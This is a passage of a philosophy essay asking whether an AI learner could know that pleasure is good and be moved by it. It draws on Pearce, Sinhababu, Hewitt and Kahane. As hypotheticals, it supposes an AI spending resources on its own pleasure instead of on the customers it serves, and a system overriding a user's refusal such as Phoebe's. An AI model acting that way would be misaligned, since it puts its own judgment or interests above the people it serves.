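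If the learner's pleasure counts, a hedonistic utilitarian has to include it in the total. Suppose the electricity needed to give Phoebe 20 units of pleasure could give the learner 1,000. Other things being equal, the learner should then use the electricity on itself rather than on Phoebe. Hedonism might therefore imply that a company's customers should go without pleasure that the system could give them, even if the company built it to make them happy.

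David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, would rule out such a learner if it ran on an ordinary computer. According to Carlsmith, Pearce believes that classical computers can't be conscious because they can't solve the binding problem, which is how features that a brain processes separately, such as a lemon's color, shape and smell, come together in a single experience. If Pearce is right, and Hewitt is right that nobody can grasp pleasure and pain without having felt them, no program on a classical computer could grasp what suffering is like.

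A learner that feels nothing might still predict suffering and help prevent it, as a deaf technician can find and fix an out-of-tune piano string. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system processes information would also question Pearce's first step. A program can already combine information about a lemon's color, shape and smell to pick the lemon out of a bowl. Pearce needs a reason to think that the unity of experience requires something more, which a classical computer can't provide.

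### Knowing without caring

According to Sinhababu, moral beliefs don't motivate action by themselves, so the learner might know that pleasure is good and still do nothing about it. A belief that something is right can move a person who wants to do what is right. Sinhababu thinks nonmoral beliefs work the same way, as when someone who wants a beer goes to the fridge because she believes there is one inside.

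On this view, a learner could know that Ann's pain is bad and use that knowledge to sell her as many painkillers as possible. A system built to torture her would also benefit from knowing exactly how bad each pain was. So designers who want a learner to promote pleasure have to give it that goal as well as accurate beliefs about pleasure.

Hewitt thinks beliefs about the nature of value have more influence on motivation. She argues that believing in moral realism, unlike believing in antirealism, pushes people to be less biased in their own favor. Someone who thinks a stranger's pain is bad whatever anyone judges may find it harder to ignore. But Hewitt is talking about people, who already care about many things and often want their attitudes to be justified. A learner would respond the same way only if its designers had given it a tendency to adjust its goals to its beliefs about value.

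Kahane's argument wouldn't guarantee that an indifferent machine responds to Ann's pain either. If he is right that reasons don't depend on desires, the machine may have a reason to relieve her pain, but it can still ignore that reason.

A system can also promote pleasure without knowing that it is good. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any beliefs about warmth, and designers convinced by the case for hedonism could build a system that increased pleasure similarly. The designers would have the knowledge, and the system would only need to measure feelings and act on its measurements. This would be enough as long as the designers had anticipated the choices the system would face. If it had to decide for itself whether to override a refusal like Phoebe's, it would need some basis for judging whether pleasure was all that mattered, and its measurements of pleasure couldn't provide one.
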